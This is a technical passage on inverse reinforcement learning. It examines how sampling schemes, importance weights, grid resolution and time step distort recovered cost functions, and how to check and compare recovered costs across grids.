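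Byravan and colleagues also tried to fit the cost with their local optimiser alone, but the fit did not converge from a straight path or from several random ones. They conclude that learning costs for movement among obstacles requires information about more than one route, and they expect Levine and Koltun's method to have similar trouble. They did not test that method, which expands the cost around the demonstration rather than around a path found by an optimiser.

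### Recent related methods

*Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) uses the same Gaussian integral to control a system whose cost is already known. It also requires upward curvature, and it derives both single-peaked and multi-peaked policies. A similar extension of cost recovery could estimate Z by summing one Gaussian integral per route. The fit could then use the choice between routes, and a wide route would gain probability from its physical width instead of its number of cells. But the analyst would have to find all the important routes and avoid counting any twice.

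Another group of methods uses only the conditions that an optimal path must satisfy. In *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems*, Johnson, Bretl and Aghasadeghi look for the cost under which the demonstrations come closest to satisfying these conditions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses the same idea to find unknown constraints when the reward is known, and notes that such methods typically need explicit equations of motion and a specified form for the constraints. Because these methods don't use a path distribution, they have no Z to distort. A zero gradient also stays zero in any smooth coordinates, so a perfectly optimal demonstration satisfies the conditions however the analyst measures the actions, but the size of the violation for an imperfect demonstration still depends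 on the units.

Other recent work keeps the MaxEnt distribution but estimates Z from trajectories instead of curvature. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) generates non-optimal trajectories and adjusts how much each contributes to Z. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws trajectories from a control policy and reweights them to correct for how often the policy produces each one.

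## Fitting the cost from sampled trajectories

The local approximation needs a model of the dynamics and considers only the neighbourhood of each demonstration. An analyst can instead estimate Z from a finite set of trajectories, which can cover several routes and come from a real robot with unknown dynamics. This approach needs no grid, but the density of samples matters just as the density of cells did. Regions with more samples add more terms to the sum, so uneven sampling can distort the recovered cost.

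### Two routes and fifty samples

Suppose people reach a goal by a left route or a right route and use both equally often. An analyst samples 50 trajectories, of which 40 go left and 10 go right. Let x be the extra cost that the fit assigns to the left route. Adding up exp(−cost) over the samples gives

Z = 40 exp(−x) + 10.

The model matches equal use only if 40 exp(−x) = 10, so x = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The people have no preference, but the fit assigns the left route a higher cost because it has four times as many samples. Taking 4,000 samples on the left and 1,000 on the right gives the same result.

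Importance sampling removes this error. Let q(ζ) be the proposal distribution, from which the analyst draws the trajectories, and C(ζ) the cost of a trajectory. With N samples, the estimate is

Z ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(−C(ζ))/q(ζ).

A route that the proposal samples more often contributes more terms to the sum, but dividing by q shrinks each term in proportion. Here q is 0.8 for the left route and 0.2 for the right, and the division gives Z = exp(−x) + 1, so equal use of the two routes gives x = 0. In a continuous space, each sample represents a volume of about 1/(Nq), just as each cell in the corridor example represented its width.

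The weighted estimate still has random error, because a proposal that goes left 80% of the time won't send exactly 40 of every 50 samples left. The standard error of x is about √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35 with 50 samples and 0.035 with 5,000. Drawing more samples reduces this random error but not the error of 1.39 in the unweighted fit.

A worse problem is that a very small sample can miss a route entirely. With ten samples, there is an 11% chance that all of them go left. Z then has no term for the right route, so the fit can lower that route's cost without limit.

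### Sampling around a demonstration without weights

Omitting the weights makes the proposal q the reference distribution, because samples appear in proportion to q. With many samples, a flexible cost therefore contains an extra log q term, just as it contained the log of the cell density on an uneven grid.

The effect can be large. For the robot that makes sideways corrections u, the true cost is 50u², so its corrections have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the analyst samples corrections from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the unweighted fit returns a coefficient of 50 − 1/(2s²). This is 49.5 for s = 1 m and 37.5 for s = 0.2 m. It is zero for s = 0.1 m, because the samples then have the same distribution as the demonstrations. For s = 0.08 m it is −28, which wrongly implies that the robot prefers large corrections.

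Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, use an unweighted sum. They assume that control through a noisier channel costs less, as in linearly solvable control. With λ as the constant that links noise to control cost, their estimate of Z is

Σ exp(−S(ζ)/λ),

where S(ζ) is a path's total cost, including its control cost. The sum runs over a set that contains the demonstrations and the sampled paths. After each fit, they calculate the best path under the current cost, add it to the set and fit again. They stop when the improvement levels off.

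Adding the optimal path to the samples changes the share of samples on each route. In the two-route example, the first fit gives the left route a higher cost, so the next optimal path goes right. If each added path counts as a separate sample, 30 additions bring the right route up to 40 samples, and x falls to zero.

The same thing happens if 90% of people go left. The first fit gives x = log 4 − log 9 = −0.81, so the new paths go left. After 50 additions, the left route has 90 samples, the right route still has 10, and x is again zero. This agrees with Aghasadeghi and Bretl's assumption that every demonstration is optimal, since both routes can be optimal only if they have the same cost. But in the MaxEnt model, a 90% share implies a cost difference of 2.20.

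Aghasadeghi and Bretl tested the method on a simulated point mass that moved from one corner of a unit square to the opposite one. They generated 50 trajectories by perturbing the parameters of a single optimal demonstration. They then estimated six weights, each for a feature made of many random Gaussian bumps, with the other parts of the cost known. They report that the estimates improved over the iterations, but they call the results preliminary and don't compare the method with others. They used the same sampling scheme throughout, so the test doesn't show how the spread of the 50 trajectories affects the weights.

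### Weights relative to a baseline policy

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reference from the proposal. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, whose action probabilities multiply to U(ζ) along a path, and a sampling policy, whose action probabilities multiply to π(ζ). The estimate is

Z ≈ (1/N) Σ (U(ζ)/π(ζ)) exp(−θ·f(ζ)).

The system's transition probabilities appear in both the reference and the proposal, so they cancel. The analyst can therefore fit a cost without knowing the dynamics, as long as the system or a simulator can produce trajectories.

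As the number of samples grows, the result stops depending on the sampling policy π but still depends on the baseline U. In the two-route example, a baseline that takes each route half the time gives x = 0 for any sampling policy that covers both routes. A baseline that goes left 80% of the time gives x = 1.39, however many samples the analyst takes. The unweighted fit gives the same value, but here it follows from a stated assumption that people would go left 80% of the time if the routes had equal cost. When U and π are the same policy, every ratio is 1 and the unweighted sum is correct for that baseline.

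Because the reference includes the transition probabilities, this is the path model from the first section. When the dynamics are random, that model overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where each action succeeded 70% of the time. With ten demonstrations and only ten sampled trajectories, it recovered a reward similar to the true one. The version of MaxEnt IRL that first estimated the dynamics from samples missed the reward at the goal, and the resulting behaviour earned an average reward of zero. The researchers attribute this to the inaccurate dynamics model. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, where the dynamics were easier to estimate, both methods produced nearly optimal behaviour.

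Ten trajectories of 100 steps can visit at most 1,000 of the grid's 2,500 cells, so the estimate of Z must have been rough. The researchers used the true dynamics to calculate the optimal behaviour under each reward, then scored the reward by that behaviour. A roughly correct reward is often enough to score well on this measure.

They also applied the method to ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The state and actions are continuous, and the dynamics are too difficult to model accurately. They used ten recorded successes as demonstrations. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, behaviour optimised for the learned reward caught the ball every time. However, one feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the measure of success. A high weight on that feature alone might have produced a good score, so the result is weak evidence about the weights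 on the other 28 features.

### When a few samples carry all the weight

Importance sampling is accurate only if many samples contribute to the sum. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w = exp(−C(ζ))/q(ζ) is a sample's weight. It equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. In the two-route example at x = 0, the weights are 1.25 for the 40 samples on the left and 5 for the 10 on the right, so the 50 samples have an effective sample size of 32.

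The problem is much worse for long trajectories, because a trajectory's weight is a product with one factor for each step. Suppose again that the robot's corrections are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and that the analyst samples them with standard deviation s. The table shows how many sampled trajectories are needed to get one effective sample.

| Standard deviation of the proposal | 1 correction | 10 corrections | 100 corrections |
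|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 m | 1.02 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.12 m | 1.05 | 1.6 | 134 |
| 0.2 m | 1.5 | 62 | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.5 m | 3.6 | 340,000 | 2 × 10⁵⁵ |

A proposal twice as spread out as the demonstrations works well for a path with one correction but is useless for a path with 100. Sampling widely made the unweighted fit almost correct, but it wastes nearly every sample when paths are long. Shortening the time step has the same effect as lengthening the path, because it adds corrections. If the robot makes a correction every 0.1 s instead of every second, a ten-second path has 100 corrections instead of ten.

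The effect of an error in the drift, by contrast, doesn't depend on the time step. Suppose the analyst from the earlier sections samples from the beetle's passive dynamics, which have the right amount of wandering but no drift towards the food. The analyst then needs exp(κ²T) trajectories to get one effective sample for a path of T minutes. With κ = 4.394 m per minute, that is about 7 trajectories for a 0.1-minute path and 240 million for a one-minute path. The passive dynamics can therefore be a very poor proposal even if they are a sensible reference for the beetle's behaviour.

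The collapse is easy to miss because the formula for Z returns a number even when one trajectory supplies almost all of it. An analyst should calculate the effective sample size at the fitted cost as well as at the start of fitting, because the weights change with the cost. A high value still doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If all ten samples in the two-route example go left, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is ten, even though none of them takes the right-hand route.

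### Proposals that follow the cost

The best proposal for estimating Z is exp(−C(ζ))/Z itself, because every weight is then the same. It isn't available at the start, because the fit still has to find C. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore improves the proposal and the cost together. In each round, it runs the current controller a few times, updates the cost with all samples so far, and then adjusts the controller to lower the new cost while keeping its behaviour varied. A limit on how far the controller can change in one round stops it from following a poor early estimate of the cost.

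The samples then come from several controllers. For each sample, Finn and colleagues divide by the average density of all k controllers,

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−C(ζ)) / [(1/k) Σ qⱼ(ζ)],

where M is the total number of samples and qⱼ is the density of controller j. If one controller goes left 80% of the time and the next goes left 20% of the time, an equal number of samples from each gives an average density of one half for both routes. A trajectory that is rare under one controller but common under another therefore doesn't receive an extreme weight.

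They also add the demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise, with small batches, the fit could lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit, as in the two-route example with no samples on the right. They report that this happened often. The density of the demonstrations is unknown, so they approximate it with a single Gaussian.

To check the weights, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations from known distributions over the paths of a point mass. They measured the relative entropy between the paths their method produced and the true distribution, summed over 100 steps. The relative entropy was 231 nats when they supplied the true density of the demonstrations and 273 when they estimated it. Without weights, the average path was similar but the variance was much too large. The error is in the same direction in the robot example, where the unweighted fit with s = 0.2 m lowers the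 cost from 50 to 37.5 and so raises the predicted variance by a third.

With the true density, the result is 231 nats, or 2.3 per step, which Finn and colleagues describe as very close to the true distribution. In a single normally distributed variable, a mean that is off by 2.1 standard deviations also gives 2.3 nats. The error here is smaller in each dimension because it is spread over several, but the experiment is still better evidence that weights help than that the recovered distribution is accurate.

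Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and with an earlier method that samples near the demonstrations, using simulations of navigation, reaching and inserting a peg. More samples generally did not improve the earlier methods, which the researchers attribute to drawing every sample from the same distribution. Properly weighted estimates eventually converge, but the table above shows that a few hundred extra samples may make no visible difference on a path of 100 steps.

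They then used a PR2, a two-armed robot, for two tasks that people demonstrated by moving its arm. The first was to place a plate in a rack. Guided cost learning succeeded every time with 90 samples, while relative entropy IRL never succeeded with 100. The second was to pour almonds into a cup. The controller trained along with the cost got 84.7% of them in, compared with 10% for relative entropy IRL.

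For someone who wants the cost itself, how well it transfers to new positions matters more. When Finn and colleagues used the cost learned for pouring to optimise a new controller for a new cup position, the success rate was only 34%, whereas the plate-placing cost gave 100% at new positions. They conclude that for complex tasks the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. The samples become concentrated where the current controller goes, so they provide little information about the cost elsewhere.

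### Learning the correction with a classifier

Generative adversarial networks train two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, show that guided cost learning has this form if the discriminator is

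D(ζ) = (exp(−C(ζ))/Z) / (exp(−C(ζ))/Z + q(ζ)).

The generator is the controller that proposes trajectories, the real samples are the demonstrations, and Z is a number that the discriminator learns along with the cost. The best value of Z for the discriminator is provably the importance-sampling estimate from an equal mixture of demonstrations and proposals. At that value, the gradient for the cost is the same as in MaxEnt IRL.

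The formula must include q. In the two-route example, a perfect discriminator gives a trajectory on the left a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.38 of being a demonstration, and one on the right a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. The log odds are −0.47 and 0.92, which differ by 1.39. Treating the log odds as a reward would repeat the mistake of the unweighted fit. With q in the formula, the discriminator accounts for the uneven sampling and the two costs come out equal.

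Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a widely used method for copying behaviour, uses an ordinary discriminator without q. Finn, Christiano and colleagues point out that the analyst then can't recover the cost from the discriminator. Once the controller behaves exactly like the demonstrators, the best discriminator returns one half for every trajectory, whatever the demonstrators prefer.

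The adversarial form can still miss routes. The estimate of Z can have very high variance if the controller rarely produces some low-cost trajectories. Adding the demonstrations to the samples helps because they should have low costs, but the samples will still lack any good route that neither the demonstrators nor the controller took.

### Sampling from the model itself

The analyst can compute the gradient of the likelihood from the model's average features, without computing Z. If they can draw trajectories directly from exp(−C(ζ))/Z, the unweighted average of the trajectories' features correctly estimates the model's average.

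Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, do this with Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that combines gradient descent with random noise. For known deterministic dynamics, they start with a list of controls u and repeatedly replace it with

u − (δ²/2) C′(u) + δz,

where C′(u) is the gradient of the cost, δ is the step size and z is standard normal noise. If δ is small and the process runs long enough, the lists it produces follow the MaxEnt distribution closely. Each update of the cost weights compares these trajectories with the demonstrations.

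The method was tested on how well it predicts each car's position a few seconds ahead in two sets of highway recordings. The table gives the root mean square error in metres.

| Method | Massachusetts, 3 s | US-101, 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 4.92 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.99 | 4.53 |
| GAIL | 0.98 | 2.36 |
| Gradient descent without noise | 0.66 | 2.14 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.64 | 1.86 |

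Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results of Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation to its inaccuracy for complex costs. But on the Massachusetts recordings, gradient descent without noise was almost as accurate as sampling, even though it looks for the best trajectory and ignores the spread of the distribution. Most of sampling's advantage over the Laplace approximation on those recordings must therefore come from something other than a better estimate of the MaxEnt distribution. The errors also measure only the accuracy of predicted positions, and the learned costs can't be checked directly because the drivers' true costs are unknown.

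A short Langevin run can distort the fitted cost. Suppose a single control has a true cost of 0.5u², so its variance is 1. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the setting Xu and colleagues chose, 64 steps produce a variance of only 0.47. Even with no cost, the variance would reach only 0.64. A fit that matches the demonstrators' variance of 1 would therefore return a negative cost. Doubling the step size raises the variance to 0.93. Adding more runs of 64 steps doesn't help, because every run stops too early.

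This example has one control and a fixed starting point, whereas the driving model has many controls that affect each other, so the error there may be much larger or smaller. In the experiments, running the sampler for longer reduced the average error at three seconds on the Massachusetts recordings from 0.85 m with two steps to 0.67 m with 32 and 0.64 m with 64. Xu and colleagues recommend using the same number of steps and step size for prediction as for fitting, which suggests that the learned cost is partly adapted to the sampler. When a second network proposed the starting trajectories, eight steps gave the same error as 32 had without it.

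*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* updates the cost after every new demonstration instead of waiting for a full set. This is difficult because the logarithm of Z can't be split into one term per trajectory. The method therefore minimises an upper bound on the usual objective. The proposal density and the bound's constant don't depend on the cost parameters, so they drop out, leaving the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the samples.

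In the two-route example with fixed samples, this difference is 0.5x − 0.8x = −0.3x, which falls without limit as x rises. The method relies on updating the controller after each change of cost, so that fewer samples soon go left. If the controller always followed the MaxEnt distribution for the current cost, the gradient would exactly match that of MaxEnt IRL. Otherwise, the result depends on how the controller responds to the changes in cost.

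On four standard control tasks, the method earned a higher average reward than five alternatives, including guided cost learning and GAIL. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, it earned 0.68 of the expert's reward, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, the difference was negligible, 0.803 against 0.799. These averages cover all training episodes, so they reflect both how fast a method learns and how well it performs by the end, but they don't measure how close the recovered cost is to the true one.

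### What more samples cannot change

With correct weights, more samples bring the estimate closer to the exact Z, so the estimate keeps any dependence that the exact Z has on the grid. Suppose we estimate Z for the square and the lane by sampling paths on a grid of 1 m cells, using a walk that chooses each door half the time. Each path through the square has a low sampling probability, and dividing by these probabilities restores the full count of 12,870 paths. If people use the two routes equally, the fitted extra cost of the square approaches 9.46, the same value as in the plain fit.

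In a continuous space, the choice of coordinates still matters. The proposal density has to use the same measure of volume as Z, so an analyst who measures density per unit of log speed gets the distorted preference described in the previous section. Linear changes of coordinates are harmless because they only multiply Z by a constant. For example, Xu and colleagues rescale the controls and sample the differences between successive controls, which affects how quickly the sampler explores but not its target distribution.

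The time step also remains, sometimes in unexpected places. Guided cost learning represents the cost with a neural network and adds a penalty to keep it smooth. The penalty is the sum over a trajectory of

[(c(sₜ₊₁) − c(sₜ)) − (c(sₜ) − c(sₜ₋₁))]²,

where c(sₜ) is the cost of the state at step t. For a given smooth cost and motion, halving the time step divides each difference of differences by four and each square by 16, but doubles the number of terms. The penalty therefore falls to an eighth, and a network trained with the same settings is free to vary more. A second penalty applies when the cost of a demonstration rises by more than 1 in one step, and at half the time step it allows twice the rise per second.

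Finn and colleagues ran all their robots at 20 steps per second, so their results don't show how much this matters. The smoothness penalty itself was important, because without it the robot failed to get the peg into the hole using the learned cost.

### Constraint inference without a state grid

The researchers who tested pendulum grids of 100 to 1,600 cells later replaced the grid with sampling. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, again assume that the reward R is known and look for a region that the demonstrators had to avoid. They use deep reinforcement learning to train a policy π that maximises the average of

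R(ζ) − (1/β) log π(ζ),

where a larger β means a demonstrator closer to optimal. The best possible policy would produce trajectories with the MaxEnt distribution, in proportion to exp(βR(ζ)).

Forbidding a region removes from the sum every path that enters it, which reduces Z to Z_c. The ratio Z_c/Z is the probability that an unconstrained path avoids the region, so the analyst can estimate it by running the policy many times and calculating the fraction of runs that avoid the region. A low ratio means that an unconstrained path would probably enter the region, so the analyst can rank the candidates as in the grid study. With the 10,000 runs that Stocking and colleagues used, a standard bound puts each estimated ratio within 1.4 percentage points of its true value with 95% probability. The bound covers only sampling error, not the difference between the trained policy and the ideal one.

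They compared the new method with the best settings of their earlier grid model on the same two pendulum constraints. The two methods were about equally accurate for the constraint near a stable equilibrium, and the new method did better for the other. The new method also used a different time step and different torques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the grid.

The candidate constraints still form a 10 by 10 grid, and the policy still chooses among five torques from −1 to 1, 60 times a second. Stocking and colleagues keep the actions discrete because the usual Gaussian policy for continuous actions converges to one strategy, but the MaxEnt distribution has to cover several.

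Choosing the torque so frequently strongly affects the path distribution, because far more torque sequences average out to zero than push steadily in one direction. With uniform random choices, this imbalance makes the log probability of an average torque of 0.1 over one second about 0.6 lower than that of an average of zero. The reward's penalty on squared torque changes the log probability by less than 0.001. Doubling the number of choices per second would double the 0.6 difference to 1.2. Removing the state grid eliminated the rounding error, but the path distribution still depends on the time step.

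If demonstrators are nearly optimal, almost all unconstrained samples follow the best path, so the analyst learns little about other regions. Stocking and colleagues suggest sampling with a lower β and correcting with importance weights. On long paths, the lower β has to stay close to the demonstrator's. For example, if the cost is quadratic in 100 independent action variables, sampling at half the demonstrator's β takes about 1.8 million trajectories to produce one effective sample.

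## Checking and reporting a recovered cost

Whichever method an analyst uses to fit a cost, the software returns weights without showing how much they depend on the cells, the time step or the samples. Refitting with any of these changed can reveal the dependence. But two fits can also differ because many costs imply the same behaviour, and the analyst has to distinguish this from an effect of resolution.

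### A refinement test

As in the earlier examples, the test uses at least three grids, each with half the cell width of the one before, and expresses the weights in physical units. Every fit starts from the raw trajectories, because subdividing the cell sequences from a coarse grid would carry its rounding errors into the finer grids. The bounds, the features and the transition rule (a fixed time step or adjacent moves) stay the same across grids.

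Suppose the grid spacing h is halved twice, giving three grids. Let Δ₁ be the change in a weight from the first grid to the second, and Δ₂ the change from the second to the third. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, then Δ₂/Δ₁ = 2⁻ᵖ, so the ratio gives p, which suggests a cause of the error.

| Δ₂/Δ₁ | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| About ¼ | Rounding of positions within cells | Add a third of Δ₂ to the last value |
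| About ½ | Charging each move the cost of its starting cell | Average the costs of the two cells, or add Δ₂ to the last value |
| About 1 | More cells within reach of each move, in paths with varying numbers of steps | Weight next states by cell volume |
| About 2 | Adjacent moves with plain path counting, so the cost per metre drifts as 1/h | Use a reference distribution or a fixed time step |

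The third pattern arises if, for example, a robot can move to any cell within a metre and stops at the goal. Each halving of the cell width in a plane quadruples the number of possible destinations per move, so the cost per step needed to keep Z finite rises by log 4 = 1.39.

A ratio far outside this range means the grids are too coarse for the pattern to show. For the beetle, the ratio is about 16 with cells of 1 m, 0.5 m and 0.25 m, and it approaches 2 only on finer grids.

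Sometimes two weights change order instead. Weights can be ranked only if they have the same units, so a cost per metre can't be ranked against a cost per second. If the units match, the analyst should refit on resampled sets of trajectories, using the same sets on every grid, to check that the change is larger than sampling error. If it is, the routes probably gain paths at different rates as the grid gets finer, as in the example where the square went from liked to disliked. The analyst should then refit with a reference distribution that gives each route the same total probability on every grid.

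It also helps to shift the grid without changing the cell width. Suppose people cross a strip of carpet 1.5 m wide, and a cell counts as carpet if its centre is on the strip. With 1 m cells, the strip is one or two cells wide, depending on where the grid starts. To keep the total cost of crossing the same, the fitted cost per metre must be 1.5 times the true value if the strip is one cell wide and 0.75 times if it is two. With 0.5 m cells, the strip is three cells wide wherever the grid starts, so this error disappears.

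### Comparing likelihoods across grids

Raw log likelihoods fall as cells shrink, as they did for Rust's buses. If the density of the next state is p and the cell has volume V, the cell's probability is about pV. The analyst can recover the log density of a trajectory by subtracting log V at each step:

log density = log P(cells) − Σ log V.

For example, consider a trajectory with 20 steps in two dimensions and noise in both. Halving the cell width divides the cell volume V by four, which lowers the raw log likelihood by 20 × 2 × log 2 = 27.7 nats even if the density model is unchanged. Subtracting log V at each step adds the 27.7 nats back.

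The conversion preserves real differences in fit. For the robot's sideways corrections, a model that gives each cell its exact probability has an average log likelihood of −0.86 nats per correction with 0.2 m cells, −1.46 with 0.1 m cells and −2.12 with 0.05 m cells. After conversion, these become 0.75, 0.84 and 0.87, approaching the continuous model's 0.88. The finer grids fit slightly better because they match the shape of the distribution more closely.

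The same conversion reverses the ranking of Rust's two bus models. The raw log likelihood was 1,286 nats lower with 175 cells than with 90. Adding log(5,000/2,571) = 0.665 to the 175-cell model's log likelihood for each of the 3,864 monthly observations makes it about 1,280 nats higher than the 90-cell model's, or 0.33 per month. Most of this advantage comes from predicting mileage.

V has to be the volume of whatever the model assigns probability to. If only random torques disturb a pendulum, the noise has one dimension, and halving the cell width lowers the log-likelihood by about 13.9 nats over 20 steps instead of 27.7. If the likelihood covers only choices from a fixed list of actions, it needs no correction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) treats both cases together by defining the density of an action relative to a reference measure,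 which can be a count for finite actions or ordinary volume for continuous ones.

If each move can only reach an adjacent cell, trajectories on a finer grid also have more steps, so this conversion no longer works. The analyst can instead compare the probability that each model assigns to the same physical event, such as leaving by the left door or being in a particular 2 m square after ten seconds.

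### Different costs with the same behaviour

Potential shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of every step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path, the added terms sum to Φ(goal) − Φ(start). The costs of all paths with the same start and goal therefore change by the same amount, and their probabilities stay the same. With a discount factor γ, the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

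Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. They show that for any observed policy and any choice of value function, exactly one reward produces both. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values and the policy imposes only n(k − 1) independent constraints on them, so n values remain free. Refining a grid from 100 to 10,000 cells therefore raises the number of free values from 100 to 10,000, unless a small set of features restricts the reward.

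Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper proves that in continuous spaces, as on a grid, behaviour determines a reward only up to shaping and changes in places the agent reaches with probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that select a single reward. An analyst comparing grids should use the same normalisation on all of them.

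The two reference-based fits to the beetle differ only by shaping. The fit to paths that end at the food gave a cost of κ²/2 per minute. The fit at fixed time intervals gave the same cost plus a reward of κ per metre of progress. Every path to the food makes the same net progress, so the extra reward has no effect. It would matter if there were food both 1 m ahead of the beetle and 1 m behind it. The first cost predicts that the beetle is equally likely to go either way, while the second predicts odds of exp(2κ), or 6,561 to 1, that it goes to the food ahead.

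Overall scale is a different kind of ambiguity. As Gleave and Toyer note, multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the optimal policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and positive scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying a path's total reward by a positive number and adding a constant. But in MaxEnt IRL, doubling all costs makes behaviour less random. The data can determine the scale only because the model fixes the weight on entropy at 1. Costs fitted with different entropy weights should therefore be rescaled before they are compared.

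### Ambiguities that depend on the grid

If a square grid is coloured like a chessboard and allows only four moves, with no option to stay put, every move goes from one colour to the other. Adding 1 to the cost of every move from a black cell and subtracting 1 from every move from a white cell therefore changes the cost of all paths between the same two cells equally. As a result, a fit with a separate cost for each cell can return a chequered pattern for which the demonstrations provide no evidence either way. Cao and colleagues use this kind of periodicity to prove that some rewards cannot be identified. Allowing diagonal moves or a stay action breaks the pattern. Otherwise, the analyst can average the cost over two-by-two blocks of cells.

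Demonstrations with a deadline can provide more information about the reward, because choices change as the deadline approaches. Suppose the reward doesn't change over time, moves are deterministic, and the agent can stay at its starting cell. Cao and colleagues show that the full time-dependent policy and a known final reward then determine the reward up to a constant, if the horizon is at least one step longer than the distance to the farthest cell. For an agent that starts in the corner of a 10 m room and can move in four directions, the horizon must be at least 19 steps with 1 m cells and 199 steps with 0.1 m cells.

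When the cost has only a few weights, the analyst can check directly which combinations of them the data determine. On a deterministic grid, the second derivatives of the log likelihood are minus the covariances of the feature counts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the undetermined combinations are exactly those along which the second derivative is zero, whatever the weights. For example, if everyone walks at 1 m/s, costs of 0.3 per second and 0.5 per metre give the same total as 0.5 per second and 0.3 per metre. Two grids could return these different answers, making the order of the weights appear to reverse.

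Observing the same behaviour in two environments can resolve much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different transition laws, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. Fitting one set of trajectories on two grids doesn't provide two environments, because the demonstrators made their choices under the same physical dynamics.

Even two real environments may not be enough in practice. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case that satisfies the formal condition, but where actions barely affect the next state. The true reward with its sign reversed almost fits the behaviour in both environments but performs poorly in a third. They therefore measure how much the transition laws differ instead of only checking that they differ.

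### What to compare

A simple way to separate resolution effects from shaping is to put all the recovered costs on the same grid and calculate the behaviour each one implies. In the square-and-lane example with equal use, the extra cost of the square was 4.25 with 2 m cells and 9.46 with 1 m cells. On the 1 m grid, 99.5% of people would take the square at an extra cost of 4.25 and 50% would at 9.46, so the difference between the costs can't be shaping. If the predictions had agreed, that difference would have been meaningless in that environment.

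In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider an ambiguity in the reward harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Someone who only needs to predict routes in the original room can therefore accept differences between rewards that would be a problem for someone planning a new room.

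Because actions differ between grids, policies are easiest to compare as distributions over physical outcomes, such as where a person is one second after leaving a given point. A successful fit matches the feature expectations of the training data by construction, so agreement on them is no evidence for the recovered cost. The analyst should instead test the cost on held-out trajectories and on quantities left out of the fit, such as time spent near walls.

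*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* implies that, if the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, estimating d weights from n trajectories lowers the held-out log-density by about d/(2n) nats per trajectory on average. With five weights and 50 demonstrations, this is 0.05 nats. Using this as a rough guide, a difference of several nats per trajectory between two grids, after conversion and on enough test data, is unlikely to come from errors in estimating the weights.

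Researchers have also developed distances between reward functions, such as EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC puts each reward in a standard form that removes shaping, calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that two rewards with different values can have a distance of zero on such a measure, which makes it suitable for finding equivalent rewards. In the 2020 paper's experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well the learned reward would perform, even in unseen environments.

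EPIC ignores constants as well as scale, which seriously limits its use for comparing grids. The beetle's plain cost on each grid is a single constant per move, so EPIC would remove the quantity that drifts as 1/h. EPIC's result also depends on the choice of transitions. Sampling cells uniformly gives more weight to areas with small cells, and sampling physical positions instead avoids this.

*STARC* (2023) introduces distances that take the transition probabilities into account and reports that they track the worst-case loss of reward much more closely than EPIC. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they bound this loss from both above and below. Because these distances depend on the transitions, the analyst has to put all the costs on one common grid before calculating the distances.

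### Testing the cost in a changed environment

A good fit on one grid shows that the cost and the grid together reproduce the behaviour. The square-and-lane fits reproduce equal use at every resolution because each fit's extra cost exactly cancels its grid's path count. If furniture then fills the square except for one path along two walls, the extra costs no longer cancel the path counts, and the predicted share of people using the square falls to 14% with 4 m cells, 1.4% with 2 m cells and 0.008% with 1 m cells. A fit with a reference probability of ½ for each door still predicts 50%.

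The analyst should choose a change that alters the number of paths in one area more than in another. Adding a second identical lane to the building would not reveal the problem, because all the plain fits would then predict that a third of people will use each route.

Moving a cost to another grid can also turn harmless shaping into a real incentive. Suppose a cost fitted on a corridor with 1 m cells includes shaping with Φ = −x², stored as a cost for moving right or left from each position. On that grid, the shaping adds no net cost to going one cell right and back. If an analyst keeps the same cost per metre but uses 0.5 m cells, each one-cell round trip lowers the total cost by 0.5, which would create an incentive to pace back and forth.

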